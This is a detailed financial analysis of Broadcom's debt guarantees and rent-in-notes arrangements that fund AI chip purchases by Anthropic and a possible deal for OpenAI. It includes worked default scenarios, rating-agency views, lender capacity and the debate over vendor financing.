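In their simplest forms, a payment guarantee covers rent the customer fails to pay, and a value guarantee covers the gap if the equipment is worth less than an agreed minimum.

| What happens | Payment guarantee | Value guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The customer misses some rent but then recovers | Covers the missed rent | Pays nothing |
| The customer defaults and the racks sell for less than the debt | Covers the unpaid rent, less the sale proceeds | Covers the gap up to the agreed minimum |
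| The customer defaults and the racks sell for more than the debt | May cover rent until the sale | Pays nothing |
| The customer pays all its rent and returns racks worth less than expected | Pays nothing | May cover the gap |

In an ordinary default, a payment guarantee and a value guarantee can cost the guarantor about the same. But the guarantor may have to pay cash immediately under a payment guarantee, while under a value guarantee it might not pay until somebody has sold or valued the racks. A payment guarantee is therefore much better for a financing vehicle with interest due next month.

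Broadcom's two promises don't fit neatly into these categories. The June backstop looks like a payment guarantee because it is tied to the lease, but Broadcom can reduce its exposure by selling the racks, and Bank of America's analysts call it a residual value guarantee. The October promise covers the hardware's value, but it also seems to protect against a failed lease. Broadcom bears the loss if the hardware loses value faster than expected or the lease falls through, according to 김 (2026), in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다"*.

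The phrase "equivalent to the first lien portion" in the October announcement could also mean two things. Suppose the senior lenders are still owed $30 and the racks sell for $20. If Broadcom has promised that the racks will be worth at least as much as the senior debt, it pays $10 and the junior lenders get nothing. But it may have promised that the racks will be worth some higher amount, such as $40, and limited its payment to $30. It would then pay $20, and the junior lenders could get $10 of that.

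The first reading seems more likely, because companies usually give this kind of support to help the senior debt get a better rating, but the announcement doesn't confirm it. It also doesn't specify who would value the racks, whether the support shrinks as the vehicle repays its debt, or whether Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic met all its obligations and then returned the equipment. OpenAI's lenders would need answers to the same questions, particularly the last one.

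### If OpenAI stopped paying after two years

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle buys $50 billion of chips for OpenAI, and Broadcom promises to cover any shortfall on the senior debt. As in the October deal, 69% of the money is senior debt, which comes to $34.5 billion. The vehicle repays this debt at 5.75% interest in five equal annual payments of $8.1 billion. For simplicity, the other $15.5 billion is junior debt at 8.5%, with no equity.

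If OpenAI made two payments and then defaulted, the vehicle would still owe about $21.8 billion to its senior lenders and $10 billion to its junior lenders.

| The racks sell for | Share of original price | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders recover (of $10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 70% | $0 | $10 billion |
| $25 billion | 50% | $0 | $3.2 billion |
| $20 billion | 40% | $1.8 billion | $0 |
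| $10 billion | 20% | $11.8 billion | $0 |
| $0 | 0% | $21.8 billion | $0 |

The senior lenders are repaid in full in every row, if Broadcom can pay. Broadcom loses a dollar for every dollar the sale price falls below $21.8 billion.

Bank of America's analysts assume that chips lose 20% of their value each year and another 25% when a customer defaults. On those assumptions, the racks would sell for $24 billion after two years, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the chips lost 40% a year, with no extra loss at default, the racks would sell for $18 billion and Broadcom would pay $3.8 billion. If they lost 40% a year plus 25% at default, which is plausible for a chip with one user, the racks would sell for $13.5 billion and Broadcom would pay $8.3 billion.

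Broadcom's potential loss also depends on the share of senior debt, which was about 85% in the June deal. At that ratio, OpenAI's vehicle would still owe its senior lenders $26.9 billion after two years, and a sale at $20 billion would cost Broadcom $6.9 billion instead of $1.8 billion. Broadcom therefore has a reason to want plenty of junior debt in an OpenAI deal, even though it would raise OpenAI's rent.

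Taking over the lease looks less attractive than a sale in this example. The rent that covers both layers of debt is about $12.1 billion a year, or $36.2 billion over the remaining three years. If Broadcom had to pay all of it, it would need to rent the racks out for a total of $34.4 billion to do as well as it would from a $20 billion sale. Racks worth $20 billion are unlikely to bring in that much rent. A takeover would make more sense if the lenders accepted a lower rent, or if Broadcom expected chip prices to recover.

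Broadcom could afford any of the losses in the table, though the last, $11.8 billion, would take up most of a quarter's free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment). Free cash flow was $13.7 billion in the quarter that ended in early August, according to Broadcom (2026).

But if OpenAI defaulted, Broadcom would lose its future sales to OpenAI at the same time as it had to pay on the guarantee. Broadcom's five biggest end customers already accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to 3 May. It might also be left with unfinished Jalapeño chips that nobody else wanted.

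### Where the $370 billion figure comes from

Tom Curcuruto, a credit analyst at Bank of America, estimates Broadcom's future guarantees at up to $370 billion. The estimate comes from a model published on 10 August and summarised in Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom* (2026). It is not a limit that Broadcom has set or disclosed.

Curcuruto assumed that the AI XPV Platform would finance its full 20 GW, adding 2 GW every quarter. Lenders would lend the money in stages, and each vehicle would repay its debt over five years. On that schedule, Broadcom's exposure would peak in mid-2029.

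The Information estimated that Broadcom might end up supporting $700 billion in chip purchases, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. The $370 billion figure is much smaller because Broadcom backs only the senior debt and customers would have repaid much of the early debt before the later deals began.

The model also estimates how much Broadcom would lose after selling the chips.

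| | Peak exposure | Loss if every customer defaults | Loss if 25% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| June deal | $26 billion | $2.9 billion | — |
| Full 20 GW | $370 billion | $42 billion | $10.5 billion |

Losses are about 11% of the exposure in both rows, which suggests that a larger default doesn't lower chip prices further in the model. This is the model's weakest point, because if every customer defaulted, sellers would be trying to find buyers for 20 GW of specialised chips with no established second-hand market, and the companies most able to use them would have just stopped paying.

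A small change in the chips' sale price would change Broadcom's loss a lot. A $42 billion loss on $370 billion means that the chips sell for about $328 billion. If they sold for 10% less, Broadcom would lose about $75 billion, and at 25% less, it would lose $124 billion. Bank of America expects Broadcom to have $85 billion of free cash flow left after dividends in 2027, so it could absorb the $42 billion loss within a year but not the $124 billion one. That cash forecast also depends heavily on sales to AI companies.

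Bank of America reasonably calls the 100% default case extreme and unrealistic. The 25% case is more useful for assessing OpenAI. If the platform financed all of OpenAI's planned 6.3 GW, a default by OpenAI would cost Broadcom roughly $13 billion at the model's loss rate. OpenAI's chips are cheaper, which would reduce the loss, but they would also be harder to resell.

Bank of America has a commercial interest in these deals because it helped arrange the October financing, which was announced 11 weeks after Curcuruto's report. In that report, though, Curcuruto lowered the bank's recommendation on Broadcom's bonds from "buy" to "neutral", citing the platform's risks.

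### How the promises appear in Broadcom's accounts

Broadcom signed the June backstop five weeks after its second quarter ended, so it disclosed the $29 billion in a note about later events and did not include it in the $91.5 billion of liabilities on its balance sheet.

Even after a guarantee takes effect, the guarantor's balance sheet normally shows only a small part of the amount guaranteed. Under American accounting rules, the guarantor generally records a liability for the guarantee's fair value, roughly what an unrelated company would charge to take on the risk. It separately discloses the most it could have to pay.

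Suppose Broadcom estimated a 10% chance that Anthropic would default and a $2.9 billion loss if it did. The expected loss would be $290 million, or 1% of the $29 billion maximum. The recorded liability might be somewhat higher, because anyone taking on the risk would want to be paid for the uncertainty. If a payout later became likely, Broadcom would have to record a larger loss, and its profit would fall. Until then, the balance sheet would show little of the risk.

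The guarantee already exposes Broadcom to the vehicle's losses, so whether Broadcom must report the vehicle's debt as its own probably depends on whether it also controls the vehicle. Taking over a lease after a default could give Broadcom that control. In Bank of America's harshest scenario, nobody can sell the chips and Broadcom has to bring all of the platform's debt onto its balance sheet.

On 27 October, the day after the second Anthropic deal, Broadcom filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission under Item 2.03, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Companies use that item to report direct debts and obligations under off-balance-sheet arrangements. The category is consistent with a guarantee but does not show how Broadcom values one. Broadcom's fiscal year ended on 1 November, so its annual report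 should cover the October promise. If Broadcom signs a guarantee for OpenAI after that date, shareholders might at first get only another short notice.

### What rating agencies and bond investors think

Broadcom's guarantees are useful because its own credit is good. Moody's rates it A3, and S&P and Fitch rate it A−, three notches above the lowest investment-grade rating. In August all three agencies had positive outlooks, meaning they were more likely to raise the rating than lower it. Bank of America thought the guarantees put those outlooks at risk.

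S&P expected the June deal to have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit and called the backstop a "debt-like obligation", Newsquawk reported. Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would rise if the company did several such deals in a short period to meet the needs of AI developers.

Broadcom has already done two such deals in less than five months. Its maximum exposure on them adds up to $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion it owed in May. The sum overstates the risk at any one time, since Anthropic will have started paying down the first deal before the second reaches its peak.

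The guarantees' effect on Broadcom's credit rating depends on how the agencies count them. S&P was leaning towards treating them as debt, according to Wallstreetcn, though it might later use scenarios instead. KBRA, a smaller agency, argues that analysts should examine contingent support separately from fixed and debt-like obligations, because the outcome depends on factors such as the other company's performance.

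How the guarantees are counted makes a large difference to Broadcom's ratio of debt to profit. Its forecast for the quarter that ended in November implies an operating profit of about $92 billion a year, before share-based pay and some other costs. Its own debt is about 0.7 times that. Counting both guarantees in full as debt raises the ratio to 1.5. Counting only 11% of them, Broadcom's estimated loss in a default under Bank of America's model, raises it to 0.8. These ratios are only a rough guide because the agencies use their own measures of profit and debt.

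Bank of America ran its own tests comparing Broadcom's debt with its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). It expects the debt to fall from 0.8 times EBITDA in 2026 to 0.4 times in 2028. If defaults were widespread and Broadcom earned nothing from AI, the ratio would rise to about 2.2. If Broadcom also had to take on all of the platform's debt and nobody would buy the chips, its debt minus cash would reach about three times EBITDA by the end of 2028.

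Bank of America thinks Broadcom could keep an investment-grade rating even then. But Broadcom could lose its A− rating and still be investment grade, and that downgrade would make the guarantees worth less to lenders just when lenders were most likely to need them.

In response, bond investors raised the extra interest they demand on Broadcom's bonds by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points between early June and 10 August, relative to the bonds of similarly rated chipmakers. This costs Broadcom little for now, because most of its debt has a fixed rate and about $48 billion of it falls due after 2030. Even if Broadcom had to refinance everything at the higher rate, it would pay only $130 million to $200 million more a year.

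The price of insuring Broadcom's debt against default also rose over the summer. Tony Trzcinka, a bond portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, attributed this mainly to Broadcom's own exposure and thought investors might expect it to guarantee more chip deals, according to iTiger's *AI Chip Financing Guarantees Push Broadcom's Credit Risk Metrics Higher*. Bank of America suggested that some investors may be buying the insurance to protect themselves against the platform's losses, which raises the price of the insurance even if their view of Broadcom hasn't changed.

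S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) lists residual value guarantees and special purpose vehicles among the structures that complicate credit analysis. Rating agencies also may not see every deal. "We only get to see what comes to us," David Tsui, who leads S&P's technology ratings, told The Information when discussing private debt. Agencies did rate the senior debt in the June deal, but if OpenAI's financing were an unrated private loan, outsiders might have to rely on Broadcom's disclosures to learn what it had promised.

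If Broadcom guaranteed 69% of an OpenAI financing, its maximum exposure would rise by $20.7 billion on a $30 billion deal, or $34.5 billion on a $50 billion one. Its maximum exposure across all three deals would then be between $93 billion and $107 billion. Moody's warned about this kind of rapid accumulation, and OpenAI's finances are weaker than Anthropic's. Broadcom could offer OpenAI's lenders a smaller guarantee to protect its rating, but they would then rely more on OpenAI's credit and would probably charge more.

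## Who lends, at what price, and how much the market can absorb

Some banks nearly pulled out of Anthropic's October financing, and Broadcom had to improve the terms to keep them. The deal still went ahead at $63 billion, the largest yet for AI chips. For an OpenAI financing, Broadcom would be asking many of the same firms for more money within months.

### Why Apollo and Blackstone want this debt

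Apollo's insurer, Athene, sells retirement savings products and promises its customers a return. It makes money by investing their savings at a higher rate. In the June financing for Anthropic, Athene bought some of the A2 tranche, which pays 5.75%. If it had promised its customers 4.5%, it would earn $1.25 a year on every $100, before costs.

Riskier debt pays more, but insurance regulators generally require insurers to hold more of their own capital against it. Athene therefore wants debt that pays a high rate for its credit rating. Broadcom's backing gave the senior debt in June a private rating in the middle of the investment-grade range, close to Broadcom's own, according to 鲍 in *AI天量募资不断！华尔街“大秀财技”，投资者热情响应*.

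The A2 rate was high for that rating. Banks bought the A1 tranche, which has the same support from Broadcom, at 1 percentage point above Treasuries, or about 5% if Treasuries yielded 4%. A2 pays an extra 0.75 points, or $180 million a year on $24 billion. Different repayment dates may explain part of the gap, but lenders also usually charge more for debt that is complicated and hard to sell.

Insurers also look for long-term debt, because they may owe a customer an income for decades. Chip debt is a poor match for these obligations because it is repaid much sooner. If a borrower makes equal payments over five years, the lender gets the average dollar back after about three. Athene then has to reinvest the money, which gives Apollo a reason to keep arranging deals like the one for OpenAI.

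Firms also earn fees for arranging and reselling loans, though the fees on the Broadcom deals don't appear to be public. A 1% fee on a $10 billion loan would be $100 million, and a firm that resold most of the loan could lend the money again and earn a second fee.

Apollo started a trading business in late 2024 and had traded $15 billion of private assets by the end of March 2026, according to 金融界's *博通(AVGO.US)创纪录350亿美元AI融资落地！华尔街大行入场，史上最大私募信贷资产开售* (2026). In July it offered the June debt to institutions, while Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and other banks traded some of it. Buyers bid between 100 and 100.5 cents on the dollar, enough for a seller to break even or make a small profit. Those bids are better evidence of demand than Athene's purchase, because Apollo owns Athene and arranged the deal, but they were only for the first instalments.

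Blackstone took more risk in October, when it committed $9 billion to junior debt that Broadcom doesn't support. The interest rate is not public. In June, junior lenders reportedly got 8.5% and paid 98 to 99 cents for each dollar of debt. With equal payments over five years, that discount would raise their return to between 8.9% and 9.3% a year, as long as Anthropic paid its rent. The $9 billion is less than 1% of the nearly $1.4 trillion Blackstone manages.

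### How the $63 billion deal took shape

Bloomberg reported on 20 August that the debt would exceed $60 billion and could reach $100 billion. A day later CNBC gave a range of $70 billion to $80 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Nears $70B Debt Financing Deal, Sources Say* (2026). By 2 October Bloomberg's sources were describing a $60 billion plan in which Blackstone would lead the junior part, put in $9 billion and seek outside investors for the rest, 李 reports in *博通联手黑石筹资600亿美元，为Anthropic等AI公司铺路算力*.

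| Date | Total | Senior debt | Junior debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | More than $60 billion, possibly $100 billion | $60 billion to $70 billion | About $30 billion |
| 2 October | $60 billion | $42 billion | $18 billion |
| 26 October | $63 billion | About $43.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |

The senior share stayed close to 70%, but the amount of senior debt fell by at least $16.5 billion. Lenders' reluctance may be one reason. But Broadcom may just have left part of the financing for later, since The Next Web reported that Bloomberg's sources said in August the money might come in stages.

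The banks called the deal Project North Star. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley began offering the senior debt to other banks on 5 October. 中新经纬's *600亿美元，AI最大芯片融资曝光，华尔街银团豪赌* (2026) attributes the same news to the *Financial Times*. Buyers of the senior debt could rely on Broadcom's A− rating, but buyers of the junior debt would depend on Anthropic. 李's *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销* reports that the banks therefore considered waiting to sell the junior debt until Anthropic had gone public and investors could read its accounts.

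In their 26 October announcement, Broadcom and the lenders describe Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the junior debt. If that portion was still $9 billion, the other $10.5 billion had no committed buyer.

### The weekend before the announcement

Some of the banks had considered pulling out in the preceding weeks because interest rates were rising, AI debt looked riskier, and they didn't think they were earning enough for the risk. Broadcom's Hock Tan spoke to bank executives over the final weekend and agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. The *Wall Street Journal* published this account on 27 October, and 董 (2026) relays it in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！博通CEO"亲自下场"，华尔街紧盯明年Q1"巨债发行*.

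The banks are concerned about interest rates because they agreed to a ceiling on the loan's rate in October 2026 but plan to sell bonds to fund managers only after chips arrive in 2027. If market rates rise above the ceiling in the meantime, buyers will pay less than full price for the bonds.

Suppose the banks have $21 billion of debt to sell, with equal payments over five years at 6%, and investors now want a 7% return. The debt would be worth about 97.3 cents on the dollar, and the banks would lose about $560 million. A 1% arranging fee would bring in $210 million, so a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the return investors want would cancel the fee.

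Neither the original rates nor the higher ones appear to be public. Each extra quarter of a percentage point on $43.5 billion of senior debt costs about $109 million a year once the vehicle has borrowed all the money. Tan negotiated the increase, but Anthropic will presumably pay for it through its rent.

The stronger protection may be the formula Broadcom disclosed in a filing that week. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and what the racks sell for. If $100 were outstanding and the racks sold for $50, Broadcom would pay $22.50. The 72.5% is close to the senior share of the debt, which suggests little of the money would reach junior lenders. Broadcom considers a payout unlikely.

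The term sheet that lenders saw also mentioned the notes that Anthropic can give Broadcom instead of rent. This arrangement could help junior lenders if Broadcom then paid the vehicle in cash, but the published accounts don't say that it would.

### Selling the debt to other investors

The banks intend to sell about half of the senior debt, roughly $21 billion, as investment-grade bonds in the United States, and could start in the first quarter of 2027. The vehicle would probably repay the bonds gradually over about five years. The size and timing of the sale would depend on the market.

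As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of how much senior debt other banks bought in November, or of any sale of the remaining junior debt. Anthropic's listing in November removed one reason to wait, because investors can now read its accounts. The lack of reports is not a strong sign of trouble, since banks often sell loans to one another privately, and these banks had always planned to sell the bonds later.

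Reports also conflict on whether Apollo has sold the debt from June, which its arrangers called Big Sky. The *Journal* reported in October that Apollo still hadn't placed some of it with investors, but according to 董, an Apollo spokesperson said the company had finished selling it. The two accounts may be counting different things, because the lenders pay out the June money in instalments and Apollo could have found buyers for debt that doesn't exist yet.

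The bond sale should be better evidence than either account, because investors will set the price. If the bonds yield only slightly more than Broadcom's own, investors trust the guarantee and don't mind the complicated structure. OpenAI could then expect similar terms on any debt that Broadcom fully supports. A much higher yield would mean that the guarantee saves OpenAI less than Broadcom's credit rating suggests.

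### Competition for the same lenders

JRJ reported that Bank of America's September count of AI-related debt was $1.374 trillion. That implies companies had been issuing more than $70 billion a month this year, up from about $20 billion a month between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. Bloomberg seems to use a narrower definition, since its total for 2026 was just over $455 billion in late October.

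The largest technology companies account for much of the growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had issued $159 billion of bonds by early June, up from $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024, according to Dealogic figures that 鲍 cites. Investors who want to lend to the AI industry can therefore buy the bonds of very profitable companies instead of debt that depends on OpenAI paying its rent.

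SpaceX has also been raising money for chips. Elon Musk said in October that it had closed $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs arriving in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). Press reports earlier that month had suggested SpaceX's chip financing was unlikely to close before 2027. If this was the same financing, lenders moved much faster than expected.

Most of SpaceX's debt is callable, so the company can repay it early and borrow again if rates fall. OpenAI might want the same right, since its credit could improve after a stock market listing. Lenders usually charge for this right because they tend to be repaid when they can only relend the money at a lower rate. SpaceX was in a better position to bargain than OpenAI is, because it had raised $86.2 billion in its own listing and lenders could study its public accounts.

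Oracle was discussing financing for chips with Apollo and Goldman Sachs the same week as the OpenAI talks. In August, Nvidia had lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, according to Campbell's *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*. Part of that money would help Nvidia's customers buy its chips.

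| Financing | Status | Lenders include |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom chips for Anthropic, $35 billion | Agreed in June | Apollo, Blackstone |
| Nvidia's programme, $500 billion | Announced in August | Apollo, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs |
| Broadcom chips for Anthropic, $63 billion | Agreed in October | Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi, Morgan Stanley |
| Broadcom chips for OpenAI, about $30 billion to more than $50 billion | In talks in October | Apollo, Blackstone |
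| Chips for Oracle | In talks in October | Apollo, Goldman Sachs |

Apollo and Blackstone each appear in four of the five deals. They mostly invest other people's money, so they can raise more if their clients want this kind of debt. But they can also choose between deals, and Nvidia's GPUs are easier to resell than Jalapeño chips, so OpenAI would probably have to pay lenders more.

A decision by US regulators could increase the money available for lending. In August, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed that data centre securitisations fall outside the rules that make firms keep some of the risk in debt they package, The Next Web reported. The decision came in response to a question connected to Nvidia's programme and may not apply to leased chips. Where it does apply, an arranger can sell all of the debt and reuse its money sooner, but buyers can no longer count on the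 arranger to share their risk.

### Limits on one company and one industry

A lender might turn the deal down because too much of its money already depends on Broadcom, even if it likes OpenAI's chips. Regulators limit how much of its capital a bank can risk on a single company, and insurers and funds have their own limits. When a guarantee is the main reason to lend, a careful lender counts the loan against its limits for both the guarantor and the borrower.

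Suppose a $100 billion fund limits itself to $2 billion of debt that depends on any one company. It owns $800 million of Broadcom's bonds and $1 billion of the senior debt from the two Anthropic deals, all of which counts toward its Broadcom limit. If Broadcom guaranteed OpenAI's debt, the fund could buy only $200 million of it, even though it had never lent to OpenAI. Without the guarantee, the fund would have room for $2 billion, but it might not want to lend to OpenAI at all.

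The fund may also limit its total lending to the AI industry. If that limit is $10 billion and the fund has already lent $9.9 billion, it can buy only $100 million of OpenAI's debt, even with Broadcom's help. Such a limit makes sense because a single slump could hurt AI developers, their chip suppliers and the resale value of the chips.

Lenders have to plan for the maximum Broadcom could owe under its guarantees. If Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt in an OpenAI deal of $30 billion to $50 billion, its own debt plus its maximum guarantees would rise by 15% to 25%.

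Guarantees across the AI industry have also grown quickly. Bloomberg put "shadow" credit support from the industry at about $70 billion in mid-August. Two days later, Nvidia announced its guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site, and Broadcom's October promise added about $43.5 billion. If none of these figures overlap, the total more than tripled in ten weeks. Lenders that limit their exposure to the whole industry could therefore be nearing those limits, even if they hold little Broadcom debt.

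### Whether lenders are near their limit for Broadcom

The banks look closer to their limit than the investment firms. Many banks were still trying to sell loans they had already promised to make, according to the *Journal*. Some sold at a discount to free up capital, while others kept the loans and had less room for new ones. Bloomberg reported that asset managers were also becoming less willing to add AI debt.

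Morgan Stanley had particular trouble selling about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre operated by Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Few investors wanted them even after it roughly doubled the yield. Musk warned in October that many companies like Lambda would fail or merge, Stanciuc reported, though SpaceX might benefit if some did. The Kansas City bonds are a poor guide to demand for debt backed by Broadcom, since Lambda is a far weaker credit. They are more relevant to the junior part of an OpenAI deal, which Broadcom might not support.

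Even so, lenders probably had not run out of money for AI chips. Anthropic's financing ended up $3 billion larger than the plan reported at the start of October, and SpaceX raised $40 billion in the same month. Blackstone was willing to commit $9 billion without a guarantee, and in July the first instalments of the June debt sold for at least their full value.

The banks in the October deal stayed once Tan offered them more, so their main objection seems to have been the price. OpenAI could probably afford a higher price, since an extra percentage point of interest on a five-year loan would add less than 3% to its yearly payments. But a lender that has reached a firm limit on its exposure to Broadcom can't take on more debt at any interest rate, and no public figures show how many lenders have reached theirs.

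Financing would also be harder to arrange for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which was about to raise a large amount of money by going public. Lenders that had reached their limit on exposure to Broadcom might have accepted more of Anthropic's own risk, but they would be less likely to accept more of OpenAI's.

A deal of about $30 billion looks easier to complete soon than one of more than $50 billion. Apollo and Blackstone could provide much of the smaller amount themselves and through their clients, as they did in June. The larger amount would probably need banks, which may have little room to lend until they sell the $21 billion of Anthropic bonds. If they wait for that sale, OpenAI's financing could be delayed until well into 2027.

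The junior debt may be the hardest part to sell. At October's proportions, OpenAI would need $9.3 billion of it for a $30 billion deal and $15.5 billion for a $50 billion deal. Anthropic's financing may still have about $10.5 billion of unsold junior debt, and Anthropic is losing much less money than OpenAI. OpenAI's junior lenders would almost certainly want more than the 8.5% that Anthropic's junior lenders got in June.

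## The dispute over sellers financing their own customers

Broadcom's guarantees help AI developers borrow money to buy Broadcom's chips. This is vendor financing, in which a seller lends to its customer or guarantees the customer's debt. Car makers have lent to car buyers for a century, and few people find that alarming. Broadcom's financing attracts more criticism because it depends on a handful of customers in one industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both losing money.

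### What the critics object to

Suppose an AI developer could borrow enough on its own to buy $60 worth of chips, but buys $100 worth because Broadcom guarantees the loan. The sale is genuine and Broadcom gets paid, but the developer would have bought only $60 worth without Broadcom's help. An investor who projects future sales from the $100 is assuming that Broadcom can keep giving guarantees and that lenders will keep accepting them.

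A developer's failure would also cost Broadcom twice, through lost sales and a payment to the developer's lenders.

The guarantee creates demand only to the extent that the customer would have bought less without it. In the June deal for Anthropic, institutions accepted 5.75% on debt with Broadcom's support and 8.5% on junior debt without it. If Anthropic could have borrowed the full amount at 8.5%, the guarantee was worth about $7 for every $100 of senior debt, equivalent to a 6% discount on the chips. Few developers would abandon a purchase over a 6% difference in price, so the guarantee would have created little demand. But investors bought only $4.5 billion of the unsupported debt. If they would not have lent $34.5 billion on similar terms, the guarantee may have created most of the sale.

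OpenAI looks closer to the second possibility. In May, Broadcom would not finance OpenAI's first chips unless Microsoft bought many of them, even though Broadcom stood to profit from the sale.

OpenAI may still have a use for the chips. But it might otherwise have bought or rented more of Nvidia's, in which case a guarantee would shift demand between suppliers without increasing the total. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, sees Broadcom's financing partly as a response to this competition. He told Reuters that Nvidia is using its balance sheet on a massive scale and Broadcom "is having to follow suit", in a story KSL published as *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The Information was more critical in June, calling the first Anthropic deal a risky way for a company without Nvidia's financial resources to boost demand.

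### How much of Broadcom's forecast is at stake

Broadcom projects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. The table compares the $345 billion total with the financing Broadcom has agreed to or discussed.

| Financings included | Total | Compared with two years of forecast AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both Anthropic deals | $98 billion | 28% |
| Both Anthropic deals and $30 billion for OpenAI | $128 billion | 37% |
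| Both Anthropic deals and $50 billion for OpenAI | $148 billion | 43% |

These percentages probably overstate how much of the forecast depends on the three financings, because the June deal pays for some chips that arrive in 2026 and part of its money goes to Google. But Broadcom may arrange more deals through the AI XPV Platform.

The forecast also depends heavily on two customers. Broadcom indicated on its September earnings call that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). Those 15 gigawatts are about half of the roughly 30 gigawatts that Broadcom's customers plan to install in those two years, and OpenAI's 6.3 gigawatts are another fifth. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, described the industry's financing as "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough to support it. Leitao presumably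 meant Anthropic and OpenAI.

Estimates of Broadcom's revenue from Anthropic have risen quickly. After Broadcom's March earnings call, analysts at Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, James reported for Tom's Hardware. At the average of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt implied by Broadcom's forecast, 5 gigawatts would bring in $55 billion to $60 billion, about half of the AI revenue projected for fiscal 2027.

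OpenAI's share becomes important a year later, in fiscal 2028, when the 5 gigawatts planned for it would be worth $55 billion to $60 billion at the same average price, about a quarter of that year's forecast. If OpenAI failed before then, Broadcom would lose several times more in sales than it would probably pay on a guarantee. In the earlier example of a default after two years on $50 billion of chips, Broadcom would pay $8.3 billion if the chips lost value quickly.

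If OpenAI defaulted, Broadcom would lose chip sales whether or not it had guaranteed OpenAI's debt, but it would save the cost of making chips it had not yet ordered. With a guarantee, it would also have to pay OpenAI's lenders. The guarantee could add to Broadcom's costs indirectly too, because it would let OpenAI place larger orders, and Broadcom would have to commit more money to its own suppliers to fill them.

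### The notes that Anthropic can use to pay its rent

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, describes a more direct kind of vendor financing. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on equipment. Reuters calls this lending, although Broadcom provides no cash and instead lets Anthropic use the chips and pay later.

Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to lease Google's TPUs for five years, an average of roughly $25 billion a year. The notes could cover about a third of that commitment, or about 20 months of rent.

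They are also convertible into Anthropic shares. Before the listing, Reuters reported that Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. At that valuation, $42 billion would be about 2% of the company. Rijo found that the conversion prices are not public because Anthropic removed several of them from the contracts it filed. Converting would let Broadcom share in Anthropic's success, but Broadcom would give up a creditor's claim for shares that could become worthless if Anthropic failed.

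Broadcom can name a financing partner for the notes, so another investor might end up holding some of them. Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the notes before its listing. In April, it put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, which gives Broadcom some protection beyond Anthropic's promise to pay. Anthropic may have to add more cash to the account.

The prospectus warns about Broadcom's "potential conflicts of interest" as both supplier and source of finance. Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could affect how much computing capacity Anthropic gets. A supplier that is also owed billions might use its control over deliveries to get repaid ahead of other creditors, or keep supplying a struggling customer to avoid admitting that the notes it holds have lost value. No one has reported either happening.

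The default terms make the notes less useful in a crisis than their size suggests. After certain missed payments or other breaches, a large part of the lease could become due immediately, and Anthropic might be unable to pay it with notes. But some breaches probably only make the notes more expensive, since notes issued during a breach carry a higher interest rate.

Anthropic would owe these notes to Broadcom. They are separate from the $42 billion of senior debt that banks were planning in early October, which the vehicle owes to outside lenders. The only reported link between the two is that the October term sheet mentions the notes.

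The arrangements could still overlap, with one lease commitment covering the chips in both deals. Repaying the two financings over five years at 6% would take about $116 billion of rent, not far below the $125.2 billion lease. No source confirms the overlap. If it exists, Anthropic could pay with notes some of the rent that the vehicles need in cash.

If the notes are separate from the guarantees, Broadcom's maximum exposure to Anthropic is $114.5 billion, almost exactly its forecast AI revenue for fiscal 2027. Its real exposure is probably well below that, because the guarantees shrink as Anthropic pays and Broadcom could sell the racks.

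### How Broadcom and its lenders reply

Broadcom did not comment when Reuters asked about the notes. Its position is clearest in its October announcement, in which Hock Tan said that the need for computing power was growing at "an extraordinary pace". According to Broadcom, Tan also said the $63 billion deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, called rapidly growing demand an enormous opportunity for lenders.

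The deal is weaker evidence of demand than Tan suggests, because lenders could rely on Broadcom's own credit for most of the money. Those who took Anthropic's risk without that support committed about $14 billion across the two deals, or about 15% of the total, if Blackstone's October commitment was still $9 billion. That is a meaningful sum from investors who could lose all of it, but it does not show that they would have lent $98 billion.

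A stronger reply is that contracts require customers to pay. Under its Broadcom leases, Anthropic owes rent even if its sales disappoint. But an insolvent company cannot pay in full, whatever its contract requires. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, Broadcom acknowledged this risk in an April filing, describing Anthropic's use of the capacity as "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". The June announcement published by Apollo (2026) also lists swings in the timing and volume of customer demand among its risks.

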